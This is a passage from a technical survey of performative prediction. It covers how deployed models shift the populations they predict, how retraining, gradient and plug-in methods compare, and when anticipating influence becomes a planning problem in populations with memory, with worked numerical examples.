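If the variance is fixed, the optimal prediction is θ = 1.25, which equals the mean of the outcomes it produces (1 + 0.25). This prediction is also stable, so a learner that follows the full gradient ends up exactly where retraining does. The learner influences the outcomes, which would average 1 if it predicted 0, and it takes that influence into account, but no prediction would make the outcomes less noisy.

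Now suppose that the variance is 1 − 0.4θ, for predictions between 0 and 2.5. Higher predictions now make people more alike. Retraining still settles at 1.25, because the best prediction for any fixed batch of data is its mean, whatever the variance. The variance there is 0.5, so the risk is 0.25. The performative risk simplifies to

PR(θ) = 1 − θ + 0.32θ²

which is lowest at θ = 1.5625. The mean outcome is then 1.3125, so the prediction is too high by 0.25. This bias costs 0.03125, but the variance has fallen to 0.375, which contributes 0.1875 to the risk. The total is 0.21875. The learner accepts a biased prediction to make outcomes less noisy.

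| | Variance fixed at 0.5 | Variance 1 − 0.4θ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable prediction | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Optimal prediction | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
| Risk when stable | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest risk | 0.25 | 0.21875 |

Whether a learner finds this better prediction depends on how it estimates its influence. If it starts at 1.25 and probes 1.15 and 1.35, it measures risks of 0.2732 and 0.2332, so it moves up. If it scored both candidates on the data from 1.25 instead, they would tie. Performative gradient descent, in the version that assumes a fixed variance, would stay at 1.25 because a small shift in the mean has no first-order effect on the loss there, and the algorithm has no term for a change in the variance. A learner can therefore fail to steer because its model of the population omits the response through which steering would lower its risk.

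The example also illustrates that, in general, anticipation leads to steering away from a stable model only if some reachable distribution is easier to predict, meaning that some model could achieve a lower loss on it than the stable model achieves on its own distribution. No model's performative risk can be below the lowest loss achievable on the distribution it induces, and a stable model's risk equals that minimum. So if no reachable distribution is easier, no model has a lower performative risk than the stable one.

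A learner may not steer all the way to an easier distribution if doing so makes its predictions too inaccurate. With the changing variance, a prediction of 2.5 would remove the noise entirely and make every outcome 1.5. But the learner would have to keep predicting 2.5 to maintain this, so it would be wrong by 1 every time and its risk would be 0.5. It stops at 1.5625 because beyond that point the increase in bias would add more risk than the reduction in noise would remove. If the variance were 1 + 0.4θ, the optimal prediction would be 0.9375, and the learner would bias its predictions downwards instead.

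### One move by a leader

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner interpret the optimal model as the leader's choice in a Stackelberg game, a game from economics in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. The leader's best action is the one with the best result after the response. Here the learner leads by deploying a model, and the population follows by producing data. In some versions the followers have aims of their own. For example, loan applicants alter their features as long as the higher score is worth the change. But followers can also respond without any aim, as the biased coin does.

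Retraining does not lead in this sense, because each refit is the best reply to what the population has already done. Miller and colleagues call retraining myopic for this reason and say that a learner should anticipate its effects instead. But a learner that anticipates can still be short-sighted about time. Because the distribution map has no memory, the total risk over many rounds is simply

PR(θ₁) + PR(θ₂) + … + PR(θ_T)

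and a learner that knows the distribution map minimises it by minimising each part separately. It would deploy the same optimal model every time whether it cared about the next thousand rounds or only the current one. A next-round optimiser and a steady-state optimiser also choose the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues accordingly class the memoryless setting as closer to a bandit problem than to a full Markov decision problem.

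Exploration is a partial exception. The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues sometimes deploys a model that earlier data have already ruled out as the best, because the new data will help estimate how well nearby models would perform. It gives up some accuracy now for a benefit later, as a planner would. But only the information gained carries over to later rounds, not any change in the population.

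In the example with changing variance, a planner might predict 2.5 for one round, accept the risk of 0.5, and then switch to 1.5 to get outcomes with no noise. This fails if the population has no memory, because the variance returns to 0.4 as soon as the learner switches. If the population took years to change back, the gains from later rounds could outweigh the first round's extra risk many times over. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the gradient method to populations with memory, but its learner seeks the best model to keep deploying forever, which rules out a temporary sacrifice of this kind.

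## What does an explicit model of the population's response add?

Performative gradient descent estimates how the data would shift near the deployed model, takes a step, and estimates again. A learner can instead try to learn the whole distribution map by deploying a varied set of models, recording the data that follow each one, and fitting a formula that gives a distribution for every θ. It then uses the formula to search for the model with the lowest predicted performative risk, which takes computing time but no further deployments.

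### Fitting a shift

Miller and colleagues worked out this two-stage recipe for location families, in which a model shifts every data point by an amount proportional to the model's parameters:

z = z₀ + Mθ

Here z₀ comes from a base distribution that no model affects, and M is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the learner deploys n models with random parameters, observes one data point under each, and estimates M by regressing the data on the parameters. It also collects n draws of z₀ by deploying the model whose parameters are all zero, which shifts nothing. To predict the data that any other model would bring about, the learner adds M̂θ to each draw, where M̂ is its estimate of M. In the second stage it picks the θ that minimises

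(1/n) Σ ℓ(z₀ + M̂θ; θ)

where the sum runs over the n draws of z₀. The parameters appear in both the data and the loss, so the learner counts its influence. Miller and colleagues liken the recipe to model-based planning in reinforcement learning, although a population without memory leaves only one choice to plan.

If the loss is suitably smooth and strongly convex, and the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters (d), getting within Δ of the lowest risk takes on the order of d/Δ data points, compared with about d²/Δ² for zeroth-order methods. With ten parameters and a Δ of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a thousand data points compared with a million.

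The gap was similar in a simulation of credit scoring. With a sensitivity of 0.0001, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a zeroth-order method had not fully converged after a million. Both methods ended up more accurate than retraining. With a sensitivity of 100, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while Miller and colleagues could not find settings that made the zeroth-order method useful. But the simulated applicants shifted their features in exact proportion to the model's weights, so the two-stage method's assumption about them was correct.

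### When the formula is wrong

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, asked what happens when the assumption is false. Their learner chooses a family of candidate maps, indexed by a list of numbers β, and fits β to data from randomly chosen deployments. It then treats the fitted map as if it were the true one. Let β* be the value that the fit would reach with unlimited data. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk predicted with β*. The sampling error is the largest gap between the risks predicted with β* and with the β that the learner actually fitted. Lin and Zrnic prove that

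excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + sampling error)

where the excess is measured from the performatively optimal model. The fitted map can make the chosen model look better than it is by at most the sum of the two errors, and can make the optimal model look worse by at most the same sum. A worse model can win the comparison only through these two mistakes.

For a broad class of problems, the sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm learns far more slowly, but its error eventually goes to zero, whereas more data does not remove the misspecification error.

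One of Lin and Zrnic's examples is a coin that comes up heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, between 0 and 1. The learner leaves out the curve and fits 0.5 + βθ. If it tries forecasts uniformly at random, β approaches μ + 0.75η. Suppose μ is 0.1 and η is 0.3:

| | Forecast | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.736 | 0.194 |
| Plug-in, with the curve left out | 0.964 | 0.117 |
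| Optimal | 1 | 0.100 |

The wrong formula achieves most of the available gain. The theorem guarantees much less. The misspecification error here is 0.075, so the bound allows an excess of 0.15, which would be worse than retraining.

Lin and Zrnic's simulations followed the same pattern. When the simulated response included a quadratic term that the fitted map lacked, the plug-in method's excess risk fell quickly and then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the term. Zeroth-order search and performative gradient descent improved slowly, and retraining soon settled on a suboptimal model. On real credit records with simulated responses, the plug-in method was more accurate than retraining by a smaller margin. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the same kind of bound and also concludes that the plug-in optimum is accurate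 when misspecification is small.

A wrong formula can also make a learner miss a chance to steer, or steer when there is nothing to gain. In the earlier example where higher predictions made people more alike, a location family leaves out the changing variance, so the two-stage method would stay at the stable prediction of 1.25, as performative gradient descent would. If the variance were instead fixed at 1 but the fitted formula had it falling as 1 − 0.4θ, the learner would raise its prediction to 1.5625 to get a reduction in variance that would not happen. This would bias its predictions by 0.25 and raise its risk from 0.5 to 0.531.

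### Learning the response from existing records

Trying models at random on a population is expensive and sometimes unethical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map this way. They point out that the data would cover only the models tried, and that a map written in terms of one model's parameters is useless once the owner changes the model's architecture. The owner must also wait for the population to respond to each model. Traffic may settle within hours of a change to a navigation system, but borrowers may take years to adapt to a new credit model.

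A firm would therefore prefer to learn the response from records it already has. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why this often fails. It assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns and does not change anyone's features. Suppose a person with feature x has an average outcome of x + 0.4ŷ, where ŷ is the prediction, and the deployed model always predicts ŷ = 0.5x. The records then show an average outcome of 1.2x. Three formulas fit these records equally well, namely the true one, one in which predictions have no effect (1.2x), and one in which the outcome depends only on the prediction (2.4ŷ). The formulas give different averages once the firm deploys a different model, but no number of records from the old model can show which is right.

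Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this with features from US census data and simulated outcomes. They trained a regression on 200,000 records that included the old model's predictions, then scored it on data from a very different model. The regression attributed the whole outcome to the prediction and did worse than one that left the predictions out. Three changes to the old model each fixed the problem:

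- Random noise in the predictions gives similar people different predictions, so their outcomes can be compared.
- A deployed model more complex than the features' own effect on the outcome also works. If that effect is a straight line and the predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.
- Rounded predictions jump at thresholds while the features change smoothly, so a jump in outcomes at a threshold reveals the effect of the prediction.

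With any of these changes, the regression matched one trained directly on the new model's data. All three require the firm to have stored its predictions, which standard datasets rarely include. The second and third also require the effects of features and predictions to add together without interacting.

Once the form of the population's response is specified, learning may be no harder in principle than usual. A class of classifiers is PAC-learnable (probably approximately correct) if a finite sample is enough to find, with high probability, a classifier close to the best in the class. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, proved that every class that is PAC-learnable in ordinary binary classification remains so under several kinds of performative shift, though not necessarily all. These include linear shifts in the labels and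 some more general changes to both labels and features.

### Compared with following the gradient

An explicit model can need far less data than a gradient method, but it needs data from random deployments. These include many models that nobody would choose on their merits, and the people who receive their predictions are worse off. A gradient method mostly deploys models close to the current one. When only individual predictions matter, the learner can randomise those instead of whole models.

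An explicit model also lets the learner move directly to a distant solution instead of approaching it in small steps. In the pricing experiment of Izzo and colleagues, a seller who had fitted the demand line from a varied set of price lists could have gone straight to the best prices, without the detour that performative gradient descent took. The learner doesn't have to settle for the nearest local minimum of the risk, because it can use the fitted formula to compare distant models.

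A learner that jumps to a distant model risks relying on the formula where it is only a guess. In a test with 5,000 records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the error of their regression and its variability both grew with the distance between the old model's predictions and the new one's. They advise using such estimates for small updates and exploring gradually. A learner that follows this advice loses much of its ability to jump and behaves more like a gradient method.

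Zeroth-order probes are the safest when the response is unfamiliar, because they assume no formula for it. Performative gradient descent re-estimates the slope as it moves, so a curved response causes less error than it would if the learner fitted a single straight line to all the data. A plug-in learner can at least check its choice after deploying it. In the falling-variance example, the location-family formula predicts a risk of 0.5 at 1.25, but the learner would observe 0.25. The difference would reveal the missing variance term, though not the full effect of adding it.

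### One response model, many objectives

The fitted map describes how people respond to each model, while the loss determines which result is desirable. The owner can change the loss without collecting new data.

Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the data fall far from a target, for example to keep a lender's default rate low. Take the outcomes with mean 1 + 0.2θ again, now with fixed variance, and let the loss be

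½(z − θ)² + 2(z − target)²

With the same fitted slope of 0.2, a target of 2 gives an optimal prediction of 2 and an average outcome of 1.4, while a target of 0 gives an optimal prediction of 0 and an average outcome of 1. The target affects a learner only if the learner anticipates its own influence. Retraining settles at 1.25 whatever the target, because on a fixed batch of data the penalty is the same for every candidate model.

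Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, built a general theory of this separation. In outcome performativity, a prediction ŷ about a person with features x affects only that person's outcome, which is positive with probability p(x, ŷ). Anyone who knows p can find the best prediction for any loss by computing the expected loss of each possible ŷ.

Imagine a school that tutors every pupil it labels "at risk" and leaves alone those it labels "on track". Pupil A has a 60% chance of graduating without tutoring and 80% with it. Pupil B has 30% without and 45% with. These four numbers are enough to serve four different objectives:

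| Objective | Label for A | Label for B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that come true most often | On track | At risk |
| Most graduations | At risk | At risk |
| Fewest graduations | On track | On track |
| Most graduations, if tutoring one pupil costs as much as 0.18 of a graduation is worth | At risk | On track |

If the learner's objective is accuracy, pupil A gets no tutoring despite being the pupil who would benefit most, because tutoring would probably make the label "at risk" wrong.

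Nobody knows exactly how a real population responds to predictions, and a poor model of the response can fail for every objective at once. In Kim and Perdomo's example, x and ŷ are each +1 or −1, and the probability of a positive outcome is ½ + βxŷ. If β is 0.3, predicting ŷ = x gives everyone an 80% chance of a positive outcome, while predicting ŷ = −x gives everyone a 20% chance. But neither x nor ŷ is correlated with the outcome on its own, so a logistic regression that takes them as separate inputs returns 50% for every combination, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the predictions had no influence.

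Their solution is a performative omnipredictor, a single approximation of p from which one can derive, for every loss in a chosen collection, a decision rule almost as good as the best one in a fixed comparison class. The training algorithm uses data from a trial that assigned predictions at random. It repeatedly looks for a loss and a decision rule for which the approximation gives the wrong expected loss, and corrects the approximation there. The rules it checks include those derived from the approximation itself. Kim and Perdomo prove that a reasonably simple omnipredictor exists even when the true p is arbitrarily complicated, as long as the losses and the comparison rules are simple.

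The collection can contain losses that reward opposite outcomes. It can also be large, because the data required grows only logarithmically with the number of losses, although computation grows linearly. But the guarantee covers only losses in the collection. An exact response function would work for any objective chosen later, whereas a learned one may have errors that optimizing a new objective would exploit.

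### A reusable tool, and one that people can inspect

A response model is worth worrying about even when its first use is harmless, because it can be reused for a different objective. A lender might measure how interest rates affect defaults to prevent defaults. It could later use the same measurements, with a new loss function and no new experiment, to find the borrowers who will tolerate the highest rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue more broadly that a predictor with consequences becomes a point of intervention, which a firm or institution can use for its own social and economic objectives.

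An explicit model of the population's response lets people examine the influence. Before a lender deploys a new lending model, an auditor could predict the default rate it would produce and reject it if the rate is too high. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that an auditor could estimate other quantities in the same way, such as how much individuals improve, under the same conditions on the data. A firm that instead tunes its product through thousands of A/B tests may steer its users just as strongly, but an auditor reading its records would learn only that each change lowered the loss. An explicit model can also help to reduce influence. Fybish and Susnjak describe a mitigation view of performativity, in which developers model people's responses to counteract them.

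An audit of this kind is only as reliable as its response model. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may represent some demographic groups badly, so a limit on predicted harm could hold on average but fail for those groups. Kim and Perdomo's guarantee is also limited, because their tests cover each loss only under the rule optimised for that loss and under the comparison rules. They do not automatically cover the default rate under a rule optimised for profit, which a lender's auditor would most want to know. The auditor would have to request that test during training, and so would need access to the model before its owner had decided how to use it.

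## When does anticipating influence become a planning problem?

A borrower who has spent a year paying down credit cards to suit one scoring model still has lower balances when the lender deploys the next one. The distribution map D(θ) leaves out such lasting effects because it depends only on the current model, so looking further ahead has so far made no difference to which model a learner chooses. When past models still affect the data, a learner that looks a thousand rounds ahead can choose a different model from one that looks a single round ahead.

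### Populations that remember

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the previous data distribution as a second input:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t)

In round t the learner deploys θ_t, the population moves from d_{t−1} to d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}, θ_t), and the learner's loss is the average of ℓ(z; θ_t) over d_t. If Tr ignores d_{t−1}, it reduces to the distribution map. Otherwise, the population can carry forward the effects of the learner's past models. Lee and Zrnic instead study drift that has outside causes and would happen under any model.

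The simplest transition map with memory is geometric decay:

d_t = λd_{t−1} + (1 − λ)D(θ_t)

One interpretation is that a share 1 − λ of the population notices the current model each round. If λ is 0.9 and the learner keeps the same model, the old population still has a weight of 35% after ten rounds and about 1% after 44.

In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, some groups hear about a new model later than others. They simulated this with three copies of a dataset of 18,357 credit records, one for each group. The first group reacted to the current model, the second to the one before, and the third to the one before that. The groups ended up with equal rates of favourable predictions, but over the first ten rounds of retraining the best-informed group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed.

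Brown and colleagues call a transition map ε-jointly sensitive if

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

If ε is below 1, each deployment of the same model brings any two starting populations closer together. Banach's theorem then implies that the population settles at a single distribution d_θ that depends only on θ. If ε is 1 or more, the population may never settle, even if the model never changes.

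Memory also makes retraining less stable. For a loss with smoothness β and curvature γ, Brown and colleagues prove convergence when ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. Without memory, εβ/γ below 1 is enough. In their example, each round's outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction, and the loss is squared error. A retrained model predicts the previous outcome, so each new outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the previous one. With ε at 0.4, the outcomes approach 5. With ε at 0.6, they grow without bound, although they would settle at 2.5 without the memory term.

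### Building the decision problem

The transition map adds the state that the memoryless setting lacked, which makes the problem a full Markov decision problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the current data distribution d as the state, and the transition map determines the next state deterministically. The action is still the deployed model θ, and the reward is still the negative loss on the data that follow the deployment.

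Let κ be the discount factor per round. Let V(d) be the value of a state, meaning the highest total discounted reward that any sequence of models can earn from d onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(d) = max over θ of { −E[ℓ(z; θ)] + κV(d′) }, with z drawn from d′ and d′ = Tr(d; θ)

The first term in the braces is the immediate reward. It already includes influence, because z is drawn from the distribution that θ produces. The second term is the value of the population that θ leaves behind, assuming that the learner chooses well from then on. A model with a poor immediate reward can still be the best choice if it leaves behind a population that is easy to predict.

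A planner behaves differently from a next-round optimiser only if it gives some weight to later rounds and the population has memory. If κ is 0, the second term vanishes and the learner is a next-round optimiser. If the population has no memory, every state has the same value, so the second term does not affect the choice of θ.

Fairness researchers have used the same construction. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes work that treats the population as the state and the decision rule as the action. The learner maximises total reward while keeping a measure of fairness, summed over time, above a threshold. The formalism does not favour accuracy or any other goal.

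The Bellman equation assumes that the learner knows d and Tr, but a real learner has only a finite sample from d and no knowledge of Tr. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) therefore place the problem within reinforcement learning under partial observability in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. In that setting, an agent cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from past observations when choosing actions. The learner does see samples of the data and its own reward, as in the memoryless setting.

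### Four things a learner might minimise

The learners discussed so far differ in which data they count. Written with the transition map, their objectives are:

| Objective | Data on which it scores θ | Forecast it needs | Does the choice depend on the current state? | Does it weigh present loss against later gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present data (naive retraining) | d_{t−1} | None | Yes | No |
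| Next data (next-round optimiser) | Tr(d_{t−1}; θ) | One round | Yes, if the population has memory | No |
| Settled data (steady-state optimiser) | d_θ | The eventual limit | No | No |
| Discounted loss over a free sequence (planner) | d_t for each θ_t, weighted by κ^t | Every later round | Yes, if the population has memory | Yes |

An example of forecasting road congestion shows how the four objectives differ. Suppose commuters check the previous day's forecast. If it gave a probability θ of congestion, enough of them change route that today's probability is 1 − θ. The forecast has been 50% for weeks, so the road is congested on half of days and the expected squared error is ¼.

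A retrained model keeps forecasting 50%, because that matches the latest data. A next-round optimiser also forecasts 50%, since today's forecast cannot change today's traffic. A steady-state optimiser considers every forecast it could repeat forever. A permanent forecast of θ leads to a probability of 1 − θ and an expected error of ¼ + 3(θ − ½)², which is lowest at 50%.

A planner can announce 100% today, at an expected error of ½. The road is then certain to be clear tomorrow, so the planner announces 0% and is right. The day after, the road is certain to be congested, so the planner announces 100% and is right again, and this alternation continues forever. The strategy adds ¼ to the expected error today and removes ¼ on every later day, which is worthwhile if κ is above ½. The road is congested as often as before, but now on a schedule the forecaster created.

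This example has what Tsoy and colleagues call rapid deployment, in which the learner updates its model faster than people adapt, so each model is scored on people who have not yet reacted to it. In slow deployment, people adapt before the model is scored. One example is an estimate of a drug's efficacy, which only lengthy trials can update. Under rapid deployment, the learner steers only when it optimizes for later rounds. If it optimizes for only one round, its prediction is unbiased. When Tsoy and colleagues add a second round, the best first prediction becomes biased, because it moves the mean outcome to where the second round will be less uncertain. The second prediction is unbiased because no later round can benefit from bias.

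### A destination without a route

The steady-state optimiser is the hardest of the four to classify. It forecasts further ahead than a next-round optimiser and selects a model to suit the population that the model will eventually produce, even if this means losses along the way. It would count as a planner if planning only meant choosing an action for its distant effects.

But the learner incurs those losses because its objective does not count them. It would go through a thousand bad rounds for a tiny permanent improvement, even if a different sequence of models could reach the same population in ten. It never deploys a model as a temporary step. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this objective, in reinforcement learning terms, as performing a single action. They also observe that the model chosen for the settled population is not the best one while the population is still adapting.

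A planner in the full sense chooses a policy, a rule that assigns a model to every state. It can deploy one model to move the population and another to benefit from the result, and it can change course if the population responds unexpectedly. The steady-state optimiser chooses where the population should end up, and the population's dynamics determine how it gets there. Only the fourth objective requires the learner to weigh a loss now against a gain later, so only that one is planning in the full sense.

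Most work on performative prediction with memory pursues the third objective or looks for stable models. So when a paper proves that an algorithm finds the "long-term optimum", it usually means the best model to keep deploying forever.

### Finding the best fixed model

The steady-state optimiser minimises the long-run performative risk:

PR_∞(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from d_θ

Sampling from d_θ requires deploying θ and waiting. The available methods differ mainly in how they handle this delay.

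Some researchers avoid the question by aiming for stability. When the population has memory, a model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the distribution the population settles into under that model. Brown and colleagues compared ordinary retraining with a version that waits for the population to settle before each refit. Under their conditions, both methods reach a stable model. Waiting can reduce the number of refits, but in their theorems ordinary retraining converges in fewer rounds because the model and the population approach their limits together. They also prove that every stable model is within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of the best fixed one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is 1/(1 − ε) times the bound for a population without memory, because small effects accumulate as the population carries them forward.

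*State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) studies a learner that sees one data point per round. Each point depends on the previous point and on the current model, so the data form a controlled Markov chain. The motivating example is a loan applicant who takes months to build a credit history. After each point, the learner takes a small gradient step that treats the data as fixed. Its gradients are biased because the applicants have not finished adapting, but the expected squared distance to the stable model still shrinks as 1/k after k steps. In simulations, convergence was only slightly slower when applicants adapted more slowly.

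*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for finding the best fixed model itself. The learner holds each model in place for n rounds, which reduces the old population's weight to λ^n, and then takes a gradient step. When the data shift in proportion to θ, the gradient has the two familiar terms, with the influence term multiplied by 1 − λ^n, the share of the model's eventual effect that has appeared by the time of the update. With n = 1, the learner follows the gradient of the next-round objective. As n grows, the gradient it follows approaches that of the steady-state objective. Ray and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to the best fixed model if the long-run risk is strongly convex and n is large enough.

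Ray and colleagues tested this with data from SFpark, a San Francisco pilot programme that changed street parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60–80% of spaces occupied. For one block of Beach Street, they estimated that an extra dollar per hour eventually lowers occupancy by about 16 percentage points, and that λ is 0.959 per week. At that rate, drivers take more than 16 weeks to make half of their adjustment and make only 28% of it within eight weeks. In simulation, the algorithms brought occupancy close to the 70% target at lower prices than SFpark had charged, while occupancy under SFpark's prices was far from the target. The simulated drivers followed the line fitted to the data, so the test does not show how real drivers would have responded.

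The eight-week wait did little harm here because the loss depends on price almost entirely through occupancy. Counting only 28% of the influence therefore shortens each step but hardly changes where the steps end. If a model's accuracy traded off against its effect on people, undercounting that effect would change where the steps end.

### Simulating the wait

Izzo and colleagues found a way to estimate the long-run effect without waiting for it. Their algorithm, Stateful PerfGD, extends performative gradient descent. It assumes that the data follow a distribution of known form whose mean, μ, obeys an unknown rule:

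μ_t = m(θ_t, μ_{t−1})

From its recent deployments, the algorithm estimates two slopes by regression. The first, a, is how much the new mean changes with the model. The second, b, is how much it changes with the old mean. The eventual effect of a permanent change in the model is then

a + ab + ab² + … = a/(1 − b)

If raising a prediction by 1 raises the mean by 0.02 in the next round and 90% of any change carries over, the long-run effect is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. A learner that looked only at the next round would capture only a tenth of that effect. With many parameters, a and b are matrices, but the formula keeps the same form. The algorithm puts this long-run slope into the influence term, uses the current mean in place of the settled one, and takes a small step. Small steps keep the population close to the state where it would settle, so the substitution causes little error.

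Izzo and colleagues tested Stateful PerfGD in simulations where they could set how long the population's earlier state kept affecting it. In the hardest setting, the old mean's effect took 64 rounds to fall by 99%, and each method had only 50 deployments. Stateful PerfGD came close to the best possible long-run loss in less time than the population would have needed to settle once. Ordinary performative gradient descent and zeroth-order search required either waiting for the population to settle or using data from before it had, and they did worse the longer the earlier state's effect lasted. In a simulation of spammers who gradually rewrite their messages, Stateful PerfGD found the optimal filter in six deployments. Ordinary performative gradient descent and zeroth-order search found it later, and repeated gradient descent ended with about 10% more loss.

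As with the earlier algorithm, the simulated populations matched the assumed form. The regression also needs at least twice as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues suggest a remedy for large models. They observe that people respond to something simple, such as a credit score, and not to thousands of parameters, so a learner that knows which score matters only has to estimate how people respond to that score.

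*Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2023) drops the assumption about the form of the data. Its learner perturbs the model, observes only losses, and gives more weight to observations from late in each stretch of deployments, when the population has had more time to adapt. Learning is slow because halving the squared gradient takes roughly eight times as many samples.

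| Method | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| Retraining, with or without waiting (Brown and colleagues) | Stable model |
| One gradient step per data point (Li and Wai) | Stable model |
| Gradient steps after a wait (Ray and colleagues) | Best fixed model, if the long-run risk is strongly convex |
| Stateful PerfGD (Izzo and colleagues) | A point where the long-run risk is nearly flat |
| Weighted perturbations (Liu and colleagues) | A point where the long-run risk is nearly flat |

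If the long-run risk is strongly convex, a point where its gradient is nearly zero is close to the best fixed model. Otherwise, such a point may be only a local minimum or worse. All five methods assume that the population would eventually settle under a fixed model. Farina and Perdomo's stable sequences don't require this assumption, but they provide no way to find a better long-run outcome.

### When a patient planner agrees

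A planner that cares enough about the distant future will often end up at the steady-state optimiser's model. Take the earlier example in which higher predictions make people more alike, and give the population a memory. Let s be a running average of past predictions:

s_t = 0.9s_{t−1} + 0.1θ_t

Outcomes have mean 1 + 0.2s and variance 1 − 0.4s, and the loss is half the squared error. If the prediction is held fixed at θ, s eventually equals θ, so the stable and best fixed predictions are still 1.25 and 1.5625, respectively.

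The planner's best policy is to keep its prediction above the current mean by a constant amount, B. Raising the prediction slightly costs B in accuracy per unit. It also raises s, now and in later rounds, and each unit of s lowers the loss by 0.2 by reducing noise and by 0.2B by moving the mean towards the prediction. Balancing the two gives

B = 0.2(1 + B)w, with w = 0.1/(1 − 0.9κ)

Here w is the share of a prediction's total effect on s that remains after discounting. When κ is 0, w is 0.1 and B is 0.02, so a next-round optimiser behaves almost like a retrained model. When κ is 0.99, B is 0.225. As κ approaches 1, B approaches 0.25, the bias of the best fixed prediction. The bias depends on how patient the planner is relative to how long the population remembers. If the population took ten times as long to forget, the planner's discounting would have to be about ten times weaker to produce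 the same bias.

Even a very patient planner approaches the steady state differently from the steady-state optimiser. Suppose both learners start from a population that has settled at 1.25, where the loss is 0.25. The steady-state optimiser immediately predicts 1.5625 and has a first-round loss of 0.291. The planner starts at about 1.505 and raises its prediction as the mean rises, with a first-round loss of 0.276. Both losses eventually fall to 0.219. Over the whole transition, the planner's total loss is only about 0.008 lower, so nearly all the benefit of foresight in this example comes from the steady state that both learners reach.

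The agreement follows from general properties of the problem, namely that the loss is convex in the prediction and s together and that s follows a linear rule. Over a long period, the average prediction almost equals the average s. A learner that held its prediction at that average would therefore have a loss no higher than the average loss of a varying sequence of predictions. A varying sequence can do better than the best fixed prediction during the transition, but not in the long run.

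Without that convexity, a fixed model can be much worse than a sequence of models. The congestion forecaster that alternates between 0% and 100% has an error of 0, but holding its forecast at the average, 50%, raises the error to ¼. In a 2021 talk on their framework, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj listed as an open question whether cycling between a few states might be good enough, instead of settling at one.

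A sequence of predictions can also beat the best fixed prediction by never settling or repeating. In Brown and colleagues' example with ε at 0.6, predictions may take any value from 1 upwards. The best fixed prediction is 1, where the outcome settles at 4 and the squared error is 9. But a learner that predicts 2.5 plus 1.5 times the previous outcome has no error. Starting from an outcome of 1, it correctly predicts 4, then 8.5. Each prediction brings about the predicted outcome, and the outcomes grow without limit. Restricting the learner to one fixed model would rule this out, so the steady-state objective is partly a safeguard. This runaway growth does not require planning, because a learner that optimises only for the next round would find it too.

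### Why the full problem is hard

The state in the Bellman equation is an entire distribution. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of person, so a state is a list of 1,023 independent proportions, and the value function has to assign a number to every such list. A planner needs a policy that covers every population it might encounter, while a steady-state optimiser only has to find one θ.

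The learner also has to learn its policy from a single history. A lender cannot return its borrowers to their condition of five years ago and try something else, the way a program learning a board game can restart the game a million times. In a population with memory, a bad probe affects more than one round because it changes the people on whom the learner will test its next model. The learner then has to separate the effects of several past models in the same data. If those effects take 64 rounds to appear, as in Izzo and colleagues' hardest setting, the learner gets few chances to check a forecast of them.

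Errors in a response model are also more dangerous for a planner than for a next-round optimiser. The optimiser uses the model for one step and then observes the result, whereas a planner applies it repeatedly to populations it has only predicted. The planner may also accept a definite loss now for a gain that depends on the last prediction being right.

Izzo and colleagues leave minimising total loss over time to future work. Brown and colleagues are interested in when simple retraining makes full reinforcement learning unnecessary. Tsoy and colleagues address the discounted problem directly. They make it tractable by reducing the population to one number, the mean of a yes-or-no outcome, which responds linearly to each prediction.

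## How far does each kind of learner move a population in a model that can be solved exactly?

The model of Tsoy and colleagues describes the population by one number, its mean outcome, so a few lines of algebra show where each learner moves it. The outcome z is ½ for yes and −½ for no. If its mean in round t is p_t, the chance of a yes is ½ + p_t, so a mean of 0 gives an even chance and a mean of 0.2 gives a 70% chance. The prediction θ_t is on the same scale, from −½ (certainly no) to ½ (certainly yes), and the loss is the squared error (θ_t − z)².

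The population responds to each prediction in a straight line:

p_{t+1} = αθ_t + (1 − |α|)[λp_t + (1 − λ)π]

The feedback strength α lies between −1 and 1. Outcomes move towards the prediction when α is positive and away from it when α is negative. The square bracket contains the mean that would follow if nobody reacted to the prediction. This is a weighted average of the current mean and the natural mean π, with the inertia λ as the weight on the current mean. When α is 0, the population always drifts to π.

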